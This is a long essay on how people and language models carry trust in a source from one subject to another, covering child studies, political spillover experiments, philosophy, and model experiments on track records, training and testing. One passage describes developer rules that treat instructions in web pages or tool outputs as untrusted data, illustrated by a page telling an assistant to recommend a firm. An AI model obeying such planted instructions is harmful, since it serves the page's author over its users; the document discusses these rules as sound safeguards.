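An assistant that knows an outlet's general reputation may still have to decide how much one failure should count against the outlet's other claims. Psychologists studied how people make such decisions long before anyone studied how language models do. They call it a halo effect when someone extends a good impression from one subject to unrelated ones, and a pitchfork effect when someone extends a bad one. A homeowner shows a halo effect if she takes her electrician's advice about vitamins because he rewired her kitchen neatly, and a pitchfork effect if she doubts his warning about aluminium wiring because he denies the moon landings. Neither term implies that she is wrong, since some carry-over may be justified.

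### Children and the woman who called a dog a cat

Koenig and Jaswal (2011), in *Characterizing Children's Expectations About Expertise and Incompetence*, looked for both effects in 3- and 4-year-olds. They showed 32 children videos of two women, and an experimenter said that one was an animal doctor who knew more about dogs than anyone else. The expert named the breeds of several dogs ("a Basenji dog"), while the other woman simply described them ("a brown dog"). The women then gave conflicting made-up names for new dogs or for unfamiliar man-made objects, and the children chose whom to ask and whose answer to accept. The children preferred the expert on 64% of the questions about dogs and 44% of those about objects, the latter no different from chance.

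The experimenter told another 32 children that one woman knew less about dogs than anyone else. She called every dog a cat ("a Basenji cat"), while her companion said only that each dog was nice. The children preferred the companion on 65% of the questions about dogs and 67% of those about objects. Children therefore extended incompetence, but not expertise, to a new subject. Koenig and Jaswal suggest that this difference comes from a general negativity bias, which leads people to give more weight to bad information about a person than to good.

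Koenig and Jaswal analysed only the 12 to 14 children in each group who could consistently say which woman knew more, or less, about dogs. With samples this small, the 44% is compatible with a true preference for the expert of up to about 57%, so they could have missed a weak halo effect.

The children may also have been reasoning well. A woman who calls a dog a cat may not know common words, or may be joking, and either could affect what she calls a tool. But knowing the names of dog breeds is weak evidence that someone knows the names of tools.

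Hermes, Behne and colleagues (2018), in *Children's selective trust decisions*, found wider generalisation in both directions. They showed 75 children aged 4 and 5 a strong puppet that lifted heavy objects and a weak one that couldn't lift a cup. Another pair of puppets named familiar objects, one correctly and the other incorrectly. The children preferred the more competent puppet of each pair even for unrelated jobs. For example, they tended to choose the strong puppet to name an unfamiliar object. Their preference was stronger when the job matched the puppet's skill.

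When the children had to choose between the strong puppet and the accurate one, they usually picked the puppet whose skill suited the job. But only those who could say which puppet was strong and which was smart did better than chance. Hermes and colleagues conclude that children can judge informants by subject, but rely on an overall impression when it gives them a clear answer. The weak and inaccurate puppets performed so badly that the children may have chosen the others only to avoid them.

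Choices between two informants can't show whether distrust goes too far. Suppose a woman's mistake about dogs means she is slightly less likely than her companion to know the name of a tool, and they are otherwise alike. A perfectly rational child would choose the companion every time, even if the difference in accuracy were one percentage point. To find out whether people overreact, researchers need to measure how much people's beliefs change.

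Adults can also confuse competence with honesty. In *The Limits of the Primacy of Morality Hypothesis*, participants read about a physician, a mechanic and a financial adviser. They rated experts who made a mistake as less moral, although the texts said each had examined the client's problem thoroughly. They also rated experts who worked mainly for profit as less knowledgeable and skilled. Similarly, a homeowner who learns that her electrician sincerely denies the moon landings may start to doubt his honesty, although his sincere belief gives her no reason to.

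### Political opinions and coloured shapes

Marks, Copland and colleagues (*Epistemic spillovers*, 2019) tested whether adults could keep two topics separate when they had a financial reason to. American participants tried to learn by trial and error which coloured shapes were "blaps". Between shapes, they said whether they agreed with political statements. After each answer, they saw how another person had answered the same question. If the question was about a shape, they also learned who was right.

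The other people were really four computer programs. Two agreed with the participant on 80% of the political statements, and two on 20%. In each pair, one program classified 80% of the shapes correctly and the other 50%, no better than guessing.

Participants then judged 120 new shapes. For each shape, they gave an answer, chose one of two sources to consult, saw that source's answer, and could then change their own. They believed a bonus depended on their performance. Each source was an option in half of the trials, so a participant with no preference would have chosen each one 25% of the time. The table gives results from the original experiment, then from a repeat with new participants.

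| Source | Rated competence at shapes, out of 100 | Share of choices | How often participants switched when the source disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded, accurate | 75, 72 | 33%, 33% | 62%, 58% |
| Like-minded, guessing | 69, 67 | 30%, 27% | 57%, 45% |
| Not like-minded, accurate | 63, 62 | 24%, 23% | 58%, 52% |
| Not like-minded, guessing | 56, 58 | 13%, 18% | 42%, 41% |

Political agreement raised a source's rated competence by 9 to 13 points, about twice as much as skill at the task did. In both experiments, participants rated a source who shared their politics but was guessing above an accurate source who disagreed with them politically. They also consulted the guesser more often, though in the repeat experiment the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

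Participants were more sensible once they had seen an answer. The like-minded guesser changed their minds no more often than the accurate source with different politics. But when two sources were equally accurate, the like-minded one had more influence.

The participants had strong evidence about who was accurate. Each saw every source judge 20 shapes, so an accurate source was right about 16 times and a guesser about 10. If a participant knows that one of two sources is right 80% of the time and the other is guessing, these records favour the accurate one by

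*(0.8/0.2)⁶ = 4,096 to 1*

where 6 is the difference between 16 and 10. No reasonable assumption about politics and shapes could outweigh that. But participants never saw the records laid out like this. They had to keep track of four sources over 160 questions, and many probably remembered political disagreements better than scores.

The design may have exaggerated the effect. Marks and colleagues let participants continue only if they could tell which sources were more politically similar to them, and 97 of 154 passed this test in the original experiment. Participants didn't have to show that they knew which sources were accurate, so the researchers selected people who had paid attention to the sources' politics. The experiment also had no source whose politics were unknown, so it can't show whether participants overrated allies or underrated opponents.

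### When wider distrust is reasonable

The participants presumably thought that sources who disagreed with them about politics were mistaken. In *Interthematic Polarization*, the philosopher Dellsén argues that a mistake on one subject is often a good reason to trust someone less on an unrelated one. For example, someone who wrongly denies that humans are warming the climate must have reasoned badly or relied on misleading evidence. If he reasoned badly, he may do the same about vaccines. If his evidence was misleading, his information about vaccines may come from the same outlets, or from others he chose poorly.

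Dellsén allows exceptions. A person who makes errors in difficult mathematics may still understand other people's behaviour, and someone with bad information about the climate probably has good information about his own finances. Dellsén also argues that an error gives the hearer some reason for doubt even when the person may just have been having a bad day, because the hearer can rarely rule out a lasting fault.

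That reply works only because the argument doesn't establish how large the doubt should be. Dellsén's reasoning suggests that the covariance in the earlier formula for the fall in expected accuracy is usually positive, but it could be tiny.

Very strong distrust is harder to justify. Joshi (2020), in *What Are the Chances You're Right About Everything?*, considers partisans who think the other side is wrong about abortion, guns, immigration, the minimum wage and several other largely separate issues. Guessing would get about half of these yes-or-no questions right, so the other side could be wrong about nearly all of them only if its way of forming beliefs reliably produced errors on unrelated subjects. Joshi finds it implausible that any psychologically realistic method would do this.

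Dellsén answers that misleading news outlets could produce such a pattern without any special psychology. He also says that his argument only requires opponents to be somewhat less reliable. Joshi agrees that someone who assumes only this is under little pressure to moderate her views. Both positions therefore allow for trusting opponents slightly less on unrelated subjects. A participant in the shapes experiment could reasonably have started with a slight preference for like-minded sources, but should have given it up as the results came in.

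Dellsén's argument also assumes that the hearer is right about the original subject. An assistant can safely assume this about the moon landings, but not about many political disputes. An assistant that distrusted everyone who disagreed with it would be less able to learn from people who could correct it. Dellsén discusses a simulation by the political scientist Robert Axelrod, in which people were more likely to copy neighbours with whom they already had more in common. Under some assumptions, communities of 10,000 people settled into about two groups with nothing in common. Dellsén concludes that distrust can be rational for each person but bad for a society.

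People may also distrust someone who hasn't failed at anything. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker (not Elizabeth Fricker, cited earlier) describes hearers who believe a speaker less because of prejudice about, for example, race or sex. Her best-known example is Tom Robinson in the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, a Black man whom a white jury convicts despite strong evidence of his innocence. Some prejudices affect a person in only one setting, but Fricker is most concerned with those that lower someone's credibility on every subject, in work, education, the law and the rest of life.

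Doubting an electrician because of something he wrote is different, since what he wrote is evidence about him as an individual. But the label "conspiracy theorist" can act like a prejudice if people apply it to everything he says and ignore evidence in his favour. For example, a homeowner might learn that the electrician's last ten diagnoses were correct and still trust him no more than before.

When passing on the electrician's warning, an assistant could mention his moon page and explain why it has little bearing on the warning, even though people may overreact to the page. Joshi (2025) argues in *Science Communication, Paternalism, and Spillovers* that withholding evidence to prevent one error can cause another, because the person withholding it seldom knows what else the hearer could have learned from it. For example, a homeowner who had never heard of the moon page would have less reason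 to question the electrician if he later told her to ignore part of the electrical code.

### People, models and a spiritual leader

Language models don't always extend trust in the same way as people. Guan (2026), in *Whom to Trust About the Unseen*, compared the two using obscure New Age statements, such as one about exploring the cosmos "as an interface between faith and empathy". In an earlier study with 10,195 participants in 24 countries, people found such statements more credible from a particle physicist than from a spiritual leader. In the part of that data Guan used, the average ratings out of 7 were 4.34 for the physicist and 3.69 for the spiritual leader. This looks like a halo effect, since particle physics doesn't give anyone special knowledge of faith and empathy.

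Guan asked six models to rate the same statements, as themselves and in the role of particular participants. In ten of the twelve combinations of model and role, the models rated the spiritual leader as more credible than the physicist, and in the other two there was no clear difference. When Guan replaced the New Age words with terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", the models favoured the physicist in ten combinations, although the new statements were just as meaningless.

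The models seem to have matched speakers to vocabulary more closely than people did. That would protect them from some halo effects, but it could also make them trust any speaker whose title fits the words. Guan used only two statements of each kind, so other wordings might give different results.

### Two villagers with different records

Another of Guan's experiments tested how far models extend a track record. Each prompt described Harrow, an invented village by a river, where two men, Oren and Teo, made yes-or-no forecasts about the river every week. A table showed their forecasts for the past 20 weeks beside what happened. One man had been right 18 times and the other 10 times. Guan varied which man had the better record.

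The model then read about an event in the village and one possible cause. There were eight events, each with a natural and a spiritual explanation. For example, a summer fever might start in the goat pens or come from the spirits of a burial ground. In separate prompts, the better forecaster, the worse forecaster or nobody endorsed the explanation, and the model rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true. Guan measured the influence of the record as

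*source contrast = rating when the better forecaster endorses the claim − rating when the worse forecaster does*

A contrast of zero means that it made no difference which man made the claim. The models gave these average contrasts:

| Model | New river forecasts | Natural causes | Spiritual causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 29.8 | 24.5 | 0.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 37.8 | 22.7 | −0.1 |
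| GPT-5 | 19.3 | 20.2 | 3.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 29.2 | 30.3 | 5.8 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 41.1 | 18.2 | 1.9 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 15.5 | 3.3 | 0.0 |

All six models used the record to judge new river forecasts. Five also used it to judge natural causes, with contrasts of 18 to 30 points, but hardly used it for spiritual ones. The sixth, Llama, used it for little besides forecasts. That isn't clearly a mistake, since a person can be good at predicting floods and know nothing about fevers.

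The contrasts for spiritual causes could be low even if the models considered the record relevant. When nobody endorsed a spiritual explanation, the models gave it an average rating of 0 to 7, and testimony moves very improbable claims by only a few points. Suppose the better forecaster's word multiplies a claim's odds by 2.5 and the other man's word changes nothing. The better forecaster's endorsement would then raise a claim from 50% to 71%, but from 5% to only 12%.

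Guan checked for this problem by converting the ratings to a scale based on odds, and the record still had more influence on natural causes in every model.

The models mostly didn't apply the forecasters' records to religion outside the village either. Four barely changed their belief in statements about God and the afterlife, whichever forecaster endorsed them. But DeepSeek-V3 rated such statements 31.5 points higher when they came from the better forecaster. This is a halo effect, because skill at predicting floods isn't evidence about religious claims.

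### When the better forecaster credits a spirit

In some prompts, Guan added a sentence about how the better forecaster made his predictions. He said that he read a marked post in the water every morning, that he had an intuitive sense of the river, or that a river spirit showed him what would happen. His record stayed the same. The table gives the source contrasts for natural causes, such as the goat pens:

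| Model | Measuring post | River spirit | Intuition | No account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 19.2 | 14.3 | 10.5 | 24.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 22.9 | 7.9 | 17.2 | 22.7 |
| GPT-5 | 11.5 | −4.7 | 5.8 | 20.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23.2 | 5.2 | 15.8 | 30.3 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | 26.0 | 14.1 | 11.4 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −2.2 | −13.1 | −0.3 | 3.3 |

Crediting a spirit lowered the contrast by roughly 5 to 18 points compared with crediting the measuring post. GPT-5 and Llama even rated natural explanations higher when the explanations came from the worse forecaster, whose record was no better than a coin toss.

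The intuition prompts help to explain why. An intuitive sense of the river also cannot be checked, but it involves nothing supernatural. Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 trusted the man who relied on intuition less than the man with the measuring post, but about 10 points more than the man with the spirit. They seem to have penalised both the lack of a checkable method and the spirit itself. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen3.5 27B penalised intuition slightly more than the spirit, so the uncheckable method may explain their whole drop in trust. But Guan collected only one response to each intuition prompt, so small differences may be noise.

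The forecaster gained almost nothing on spiritual causes by crediting a spirit. His contrast on those causes fell in five models and rose by about one point in Qwen3.5 27B. A single figure comparing natural and spiritual causes could hide this. In DeepSeek-V3, his spiritual contrast fell from 2.3 to −0.1, but his natural contrast fell much further, so the gap between them shrank by 15.6 points. The smaller gap could be misread as a sign that crediting the spirit had given him some authority on spiritual matters.

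### A village where spirits exist

Guan also told the models that they had lived in Harrow all their lives and that everyone there knew the river, the mill and the burial ground had spirits. When nobody endorsed a spiritual explanation, this background raised the models' ratings of it to between 26 and 63, so testimony had more room to change the ratings.

Four models still used the record more for natural causes than for spiritual ones. The contrasts were 25 to 27 points for natural causes and 5 to 9 for spiritual ones in Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and 13 and 5 in DeepSeek-V3. Qwen3.5 27B used the record about equally for both, so its earlier gap probably came from its very low starting ratings. Llama again made little use of the record for either kind of cause.

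If spirits exist and one of them gives a man accurate forecasts, he may well know what other spirits are doing. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only model whose answers clearly fit this reasoning. Its contrast for spiritual causes was 3.0 when the better forecaster used a measuring post and 14.4 when he attributed his forecasts to the spirit. Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3 gave him no extra credit on spiritual causes, and Qwen3.5 27B gave him more credit on both kinds of cause.

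In this version, the models' trust in the villager on natural causes also fell less when he credited a spirit. Guan's figures imply a fall of about 8 points in Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, compared with 15 and 18 in the original version, and little or no fall in the other models. This makes sense, because a villager who credits a real spirit hasn't made a mistake. But the models may have been playing the part of a believer, and all except Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered each prompt only once.

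### Whether the penalty is an error

Someone who guessed would get at least 18 out of 20 forecasts right only about once in 5,000 attempts, so the forecaster must have some information about the river, perhaps from signs he notices without realising it. A model that trusted his next river forecast much less because of his claim about the spirit would be ignoring good evidence.

But Guan measured the penalty on other subjects, such as the cause of a fever, where the man's record is a weaker guide. If there are no river spirits, he is wrong about what causes his own success, which is some reason to doubt him on other causal questions, such as whether a fever comes from goats. The measuring post, by contrast, suggests that he observes things carefully. It is therefore reasonable to trust him somewhat less when he credits the spirits.

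The larger penalties still seem excessive. Suppose a listener is 70% sure that the forecaster is a good judge of causes, and thinks good judges are right 80% of the time and poor ones half the time. If the listener gives a claim a 50% chance of being true, the forecaster's word raises that to 71%. If poor judges are twice as likely as good ones to credit a spirit, hearing his story lowers the figure by 5 points, to 66%. For it to fall by 18 points, poor judges would have to be 21 times as likely to credit a spirit. That is hard to believe in a small farming village, where sensible people may have grown up with such stories.

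His belief in spirits might even make some of his claims more convincing. You would expect him to blame spirits for a fever, so when he blames the goat pens instead, he may have seen evidence that the goats are the cause.

Like the electrician's moon page, the river spirit example involves a source with useful practical knowledge who holds a strange belief, and the listener has to decide whether that belief affects a practical claim. Guan's experiment also separates the belief from the record by keeping the record identical in every version.

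However, unlike the electrician's belief about the moon, the forecaster's strange belief is about how he does his work. He also has a record of success on a related subject, and the models saw no checked claim that he got badly wrong on an unrelated subject. Guan compared him with a man who did no better than chance rather than someone with an unknown record, so the contrasts mix trust in a good forecaster with distrust of a poor one. Neither this experiment nor the earlier ones on named outlets and invented sources shows how much less a model would believe an electrician about wiring after reading his page about the moon.

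## How trust that depends on the subject could be trained

A developer who wanted an assistant to treat the electrician's two pages differently would have to decide what behavior to ask for, then find training that produces it. Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and both train their models to follow them. These documents could include a rule about sources.

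### What developers ask for

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic wants its model, Claude, to use good judgement about "conversational inputs", which include documents, search results and the output of software tools. Claude can reasonably trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence that it is faulty, and should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites".

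That passage separates better sources from worse ones without mentioning the subject of the claim. It doesn't settle the electrician's case, because his site is unreliable about the moon but reliable about wiring. A model could follow the advice by distrusting either the whole site or only the moon page.

Another passage does allow trust to vary by subject. A company that builds a product on Claude may tell it to trust what users say about their occupation. Claude would then have more reason to believe a user who says she is a nurse, but no new reason to believe what she says about wiring.

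Anthropic is more definite about orders. If a web page or an email contains instructions, Claude should treat them as information and need not obey them. OpenAI adopted a similar rule in the 2024 version of its Model Spec. *On OpenAI's Model Spec* quotes the rule, under which models should assume that quoted text, attached files and tool outputs contain "untrusted data". "Untrusted" here means that the text has no authority to give orders. A model that took it to mean that the text lacks credibility would doubt everything it retrieved. If the electrician's page tells an assistant to recommend his firm, the assistant need not obey, but the page may still be correct about aluminium connections.

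OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes a "chain of command" for deciding which instructions to follow when OpenAI, developers and users give conflicting ones. This too is about obedience, which is a separate question from whose claims to believe.

In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the Spec around five values, including honesty, as it announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's uncertainty, so an assistant that can't tell whether the electrician is right should say so. A new subsection on context explains how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what people want. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, summarises part of the advice as using a person's history without overgeneralising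 from it. The same advice would suit an assistant weighing a source's history.

Mowshowitz's main new criticism is that many of the Spec's added examples have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. A rule about sources could easily have the same weakness. An example comparing an encyclopedia with fan fiction would teach a model very little about how to treat an electrician who is right on one page and wrong on another.

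Written guidance changes a model's behaviour only if it affects training. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reported that Anthropic uses its constitution to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. Suppose a model drafts two replies to the homeowner. One dismisses the electrician as a crank, and the other explains that his moon page has little bearing on wiring. If the ranking depended only on the advice to be sceptical of unreliable websites, the dismissive reply might rank higher. Adding a sentence about judging sources by subject would favour the other reply. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* says that the company may also give Claude more detailed guidelines on topics such as medical advice and tool integrations, and those guidelines might be a better place for the sentence. But Anthropic warns that Claude's behaviour may not always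 match the constitution, so developers also need to know what the model learns from the rest of training.

### What models may learn without being told

A model in training can predict text better if it infers what kind of person wrote it. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) proposed that models group authors with common features into "personas" and use these personas to tell true statements from false ones and to predict what an author will say in a new context. The researchers could often predict from a model's internal activity, before it answered, whether the answer would be truthful. Training a model to answer truthfully on some topics also made it more truthful on others.

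If people who deny the moon landings are slightly less reliable than others about wiring, a model that has read enough of their writing could learn to carry over roughly the right amount of distrust. But prediction training rewards the model only for predicting what people write, not for knowing who is right. To learn how much to distrust these people about wiring, the model would also need to learn the truth about wiring from somewhere else. And it would need to see the same people write about both subjects, but a page about wiring seldom includes its author's views on the moon landings.

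In the 2023 paper *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues replaced the names of famous people with random strings and trained a model on statements linking each string to a person. Each statement began with one of two meaningless markers, and only the statements with one of these markers agreed with the other facts in the training data. The researchers then trained the model on new marked statements, with no such facts to check them against. The model later answered questions as if it had absorbed more from the new statements with the reliable marker.

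In ordinary training, a web address or a style of writing might act as such a marker. A model could then learn less from the electrician's wiring page because it resembles pages by people who are usually wrong. This would be hard to correct afterwards. The markers in the experiment were reliable or unreliable regardless of subject, so the result doesn't show that a model can learn to trust an author on one subject but not another.

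Both experiments used models far smaller than today's. They suggest that training can teach some habits of trust by accident, but a developer who relied on this would have little control over which habits a model learned.

### Giving the model a record to read

A developer can also show the model a source's record and train it to use that record. Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) did this with groups of language models in *Epistemic Context Learning*. One model answered a question after seeing the answers of other models, its "peers", and how each peer had answered five earlier questions.

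The researchers' first experiments used two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. They trained two small models by reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct final answers. Then they swapped the peers' reliability, so a model that relied on the peers' records would do badly on the new question.

The swap made little difference. When Qwen 2.5-3B could read the peers' reasoning, its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 81.1% on maths problems and rose from 86.5% to 89.2% on coding problems. The model had mostly learned to judge the new answers and ignore who gave them.

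That isn't always a mistake, since a model that can check the reasoning doesn't need the record. But these models weren't good at checking answers for themselves. When both peers were wrong, accuracy fell below 50% in every test and was 5% in two.

Zhou and colleagues then divided the task into two steps. In the first, the model receives only the history, writes a profile of each peer, and then names the most reliable one. In the second, it receives the profiles instead of the history, along with the new question and the peers' answers to it. The model earns one point in the first step for naming the right peer and a separate reward in the second for a correct final answer.

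Hiding the new question during the first step was important. When the researchers gave the naming reward to a model that saw everything at once, its accuracy on maths fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in the version where peers gave answers without reasoning. The model had learned to guess the reliable peer from the new answers instead of from the history.

The table shows how each change affected Qwen 2.5-3B:

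| Method | Maths, peers show reasoning | Coding, answers only | Coding, peers show reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step, no training | 56.7% | 50.0% | 66.2% |
| Two steps, no training | 67.6% | 75.7% | 74.3% |
| One step, trained | 86.5% | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| Two steps, trained on final answers | 94.6% | 77.0% | 91.9% |
| Two steps, also rewarded for naming the reliable peer | 100% | 89.2% | 100% |

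These percentages are consistent with tests of only 37 maths and 74 coding problems, so differences of a few points could be chance.

The researchers then tested larger models with four peers, using 90 questions from a broad knowledge test and 40 difficult science questions. In an "adversarial" version, one peer always defended the right answer and the other three made deliberate small errors. When the peers gave only answers, Gemini 3 Pro got 36 of the 40 science questions right without the history and all 40 with the two-step method. Qwen 3-4B went from 19 to 27.

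The results were less consistent in a "natural" version, where the peers were four real models of different abilities, all trying to answer correctly. Qwen 3-4B improved from 17 to 28 correct answers on the science questions when the peers gave only answers, but fell from 33 to 31 when they also gave their reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash fell from 37 to 34 in both cases. Its strongest peer was also Gemini 3 Flash, and Zhou and colleagues suspect that a model gains little from a peer that knows the same things.

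When the researchers swapped the peers' reliability again, models using the two-step method did much worse, with a drop of more than 40% for Gemini 3 Flash. This shows that the models were now using the records, and that doing so can hurt performance when a source changes. Zhou and colleagues warn that a model could rely too heavily on a peer that used to be reliable and has since failed or come under an attacker's control.

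Their formal description of the history includes past questions and answers but not the correct solutions. A model that has to mark the old answers itself will tend to favour peers who share its mistakes.

### What wholly reliable peers teach

In the two-peer and adversarial experiments, a peer that got one question wrong got them all wrong. Training in those experiments therefore rewards a model for following the courtroom maxim "false in one thing, false in everything." A model that kept this habit elsewhere would reject the electrician's warning because of his moon page.

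Each peer in the natural version got some questions right and some wrong, but the same peer was meant to be the strongest on every question. The researchers didn't make one peer good at physics and bad at law, so the model had no reason to learn that a peer's reliability can vary by subject. The naming reward was the same whether the best peer was ahead by one percentage point or by fifty, so it could teach a model which source to prefer but not how much to adjust its belief.

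Hiding the new question creates another difficulty, because the model doesn't know the question's subject in the first step. A profile that states only "this peer is reliable" doesn't separate the peer's reliability on wiring from its reliability on space flight. A developer could ask for a separate profile for each subject, or reveal the subject and hide the rest of the question.

The training data would also need to change. A developer could invent sources and give each one a different accuracy on wiring, tax law and medicine. In some sets of examples, sources that were bad at medicine would also tend to be bad at wiring, and in others the two would be unrelated. The developer would give the model the records of twenty sources on both subjects, so it could estimate how strongly accuracy in one predicted accuracy in the other within that set. The model would then estimate the probability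 that a wiring claim was true when it came from a new source that had been wrong about medicine. Its reward would depend on how well its probabilities matched the outcomes.

Training examples should vary in how far a source's unreliability on one subject predicts unreliability on others, because a model trained on only one degree of carry-over would probably learn to assume it every time. Some examples could also explain why a source was unreliable. If a fictional doctor lied about a supplement he sells, the model should become much more suspicious of his claims about his other products than of his claims about tax.

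Ashkinaze and colleagues released more than 280,000 questions that developers could use for training, almost all of them about World Bank statistics. In their test, the researchers chose the outlet and the error independently, so a reliable outlet's figure was no more likely to be true than an unreliable one's. That design is good for measuring a model's existing habits, but training on examples built the same way would teach a model to ignore sources. In training examples, reliable sources would have to be right more often than unreliable ones.

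### Combining two records

A model trained in this way would need to combine what it knows about a source from other subjects with the source's record on the current one. A simple formula does this:

*estimated accuracy = (k × m + correct answers on this subject) / (k + answers on this subject)*

Here *m* is the accuracy the model predicts for this subject from evidence on other subjects, and *k* is the weight of that prediction, measured in checked answers. If *k* is 4, the prediction counts as much as four checked answers on this subject, with a share *m* of them correct.

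Suppose someone has checked the electrician's claims about wiring and found 90% of them correct. The estimate depends on how many claims that was:

| Checked claims on wiring | Estimate if *m* is 50% | Estimate if *m* is 80% | Weight of the other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| 10, of which 9 correct | 79% | 87% | 29% |
| 40, of which 36 correct | 86% | 89% | 9% |

With no record on wiring, the model has only *m*. After 40 claims, it hardly matters what the electrician thinks about the moon.

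The right value of *k* depends on how much sources with the same *m* differ from one another on this subject. If *v* is the variance of their true accuracies, then

*k = m(1 − m)/v − 1*

For example, if *m* is 80% and the standard deviation of the accuracies is 18 percentage points, *k* is about 4. Licensed electricians may differ much less. If their standard deviation is 8 points, *k* is 24, and the estimate for an electrician who gets nine out of ten right rises only from 80% to 83%, because a good run is mostly luck when accuracies vary so little. In the earlier example of careful and careless sources, *k* would be about 7.

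Carry-over affects both *m* and *k*. If accuracy on other subjects is a good guide to accuracy on wiring, a failure elsewhere should lower *m* further. Sources with the same *m* will also be more alike, so *k* should be larger, and a source's record on wiring should take longer to outweigh the failure.

In the worked example with a carry-over of 30%, one error on another subject lowered expected accuracy from 81% to 78%. If *k* is 4, checking ten claims about wiring shrinks that gap to less than one point.

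The formula treats every checked claim on a subject alike, so a developer has to decide which claims belong together. For example, ten pieces of free advice to neighbours would be a poor guide to how reliable the electrician is when he stands to earn thousands of dollars from rewiring a house.

### Scoring sources by topic

Truth-discovery algorithms, which reconcile conflicting data, can likewise give each source one trust score or several. A typical algorithm starts by treating the most common answer to each question as correct. It scores each source by how often it gave those answers, then recounts the answers, giving more weight to sources with higher scores. It repeats these steps until the results stop changing. Some versions keep a separate score for each topic. One of these, FaitCrowd (Ma and colleagues, 2015), also infers the topics from the wording of the questions.

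Separate scores can reverse the conclusion. Suppose the electrician has been right on 9 of 10 questions about wiring and 2 of 10 about space flight, while two general news sites have each been right on 7 of 10 in both subjects. The electrician now says that a connector is dangerous, and both sites say it is safe. If the model starts with an open mind and the three sources make their errors independently, the chance that the electrician is right depends on how the model scores him:

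| Method of scoring | Electrician's estimated accuracy | Chance that he is right about the connector |
|---|---|---|
| One score for both subjects | 55% | 18% |
| Wiring only | 90% | 62% |
| Pooled, with *k* = 4 and *m* = 50% | 79% | 40% |
| Pooled, with *k* = 4 and *m* = 80% | 87% | 55% |

A single score counts the electrician's mistakes about space as much as his successes with wiring, and the model's answer then agrees with the news sites. Scoring him on wiring alone shifts the answer in his favour, but it treats nine out of ten as his true accuracy, although a source that is right 80% of the time will often do that well by luck. The pooled estimates fall between these two scores, and in this case the value of *m* determines which answer the model gives, even though it changes his estimated accuracy by only eight points. Failures on other subjects therefore matter most when the remaining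 evidence is closely balanced.

Truth-discovery algorithms can work without a set of verified answers, which is useful when nobody has checked most of the claims. However, they use agreement to estimate accuracy, so they can score sources too highly if many of them copy the same error. This problem is worse on narrow topics, where a few websites may supply all the answers. A developer could reduce it by starting each topic's score from the pooled estimate and including claims that people have checked independently.

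Such records are scarce, and even Wikipedia's ratings by topic don't come from counting errors.

### Prompts and training

A developer can also change how a model uses sources through its instructions, which is much cheaper than training. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared several prompts with their plain question. Asking the model to rate the outlet before answering raised source discernment from about 0.03 to 0.089. They also used a "Bayesian" prompt to tell models to combine their own answer with the new evidence in proportion to the outlet's reliability. This improved source discernment too, but the models changed their answers too much and gave up correct ones more often.

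Asking a model to check whether its original answer was correct made it better at keeping correct answers, and asking it to reason step by step made it better at judging the claim itself. The researchers recommend adding such instructions to products that search the web. A developer could also tell the model to consider how reliable the source is on this kind of claim and what probably caused any past failure.

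The two-step method also helped without training. When peers gave only answers, it raised Qwen 2.5-3B's coding accuracy from 50.0% to 75.7%, the same accuracy the one-step method reached after training. Most of the larger models, which had no extra training, also did better with the two steps in the adversarial version. The small models needed training to reach their best results. For a large model that can already interpret a record sensibly, a developer might gain more from making it look at the record first than from training it further.

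Prompts are also easier to correct than training. If the electrician takes down his moon page, a developer can update a record that the assistant retrieves, but can't easily remove what the model learned in training. But a prompt works only if someone includes it and the model follows it. Pradhan and Goley's experiment showed that a model can identify a flaw in a source's statistics and still use the source's figure.

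Training could therefore teach the model how to weigh a source's record, while a search tool or prompt supplied the records of real sources, with the subject and date of each checked claim. The training would use invented sources so that the model had no real reputations to memorise. If an assistant had no record for the electrician, it would have to rely on a general estimate of how well failures in one subject predict failures in another.

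## How such trust could be tested

To test an assistant trained to make such estimates, a developer needs to know how much its trust in the electrician should fall after it reads his moon page. A test that checked only whether trust fell would accept a drop of one percentage point or of fifty.

### What existing tests measure

Many tests measure only whether a model responds to a source's record. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) wrote 500 invented scenarios, including conflicts in which one of two sources had the better history. They swapped the histories and measured how much each of 13 models changed its choices. GPT-6 Sol reversed its choices completely, Claude Opus 4.7 shifted by 33 percentage points, and Qwen3.8 27B didn't shift at all. All three could identify the source with the better history at least about 99% of the time.

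As in the experiments on children, a choice between two sources can't show whether distrust goes too far. GPT-6 Sol would get the same score whether it discounted the weaker source by the right amount or far too much. Zhang and colleagues count a choice as correct only after they add trusted evidence that settles the matter.

Ravikiran and Vohra (2026), in *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, stated a source's accuracy as a number. They asked four models multiple-choice questions, then repeated each question with a sentence saying that the source had chosen a particular wrong option. The table shows how often the models gave up a right answer for that option:

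| Model | Source right 20% of the time | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 2% | 20% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 1% | 9% | 59% |
| GPT-5.4 | 7% | 7% | 10% |
| Qwen3 32B | 27% | 28% | 26% |

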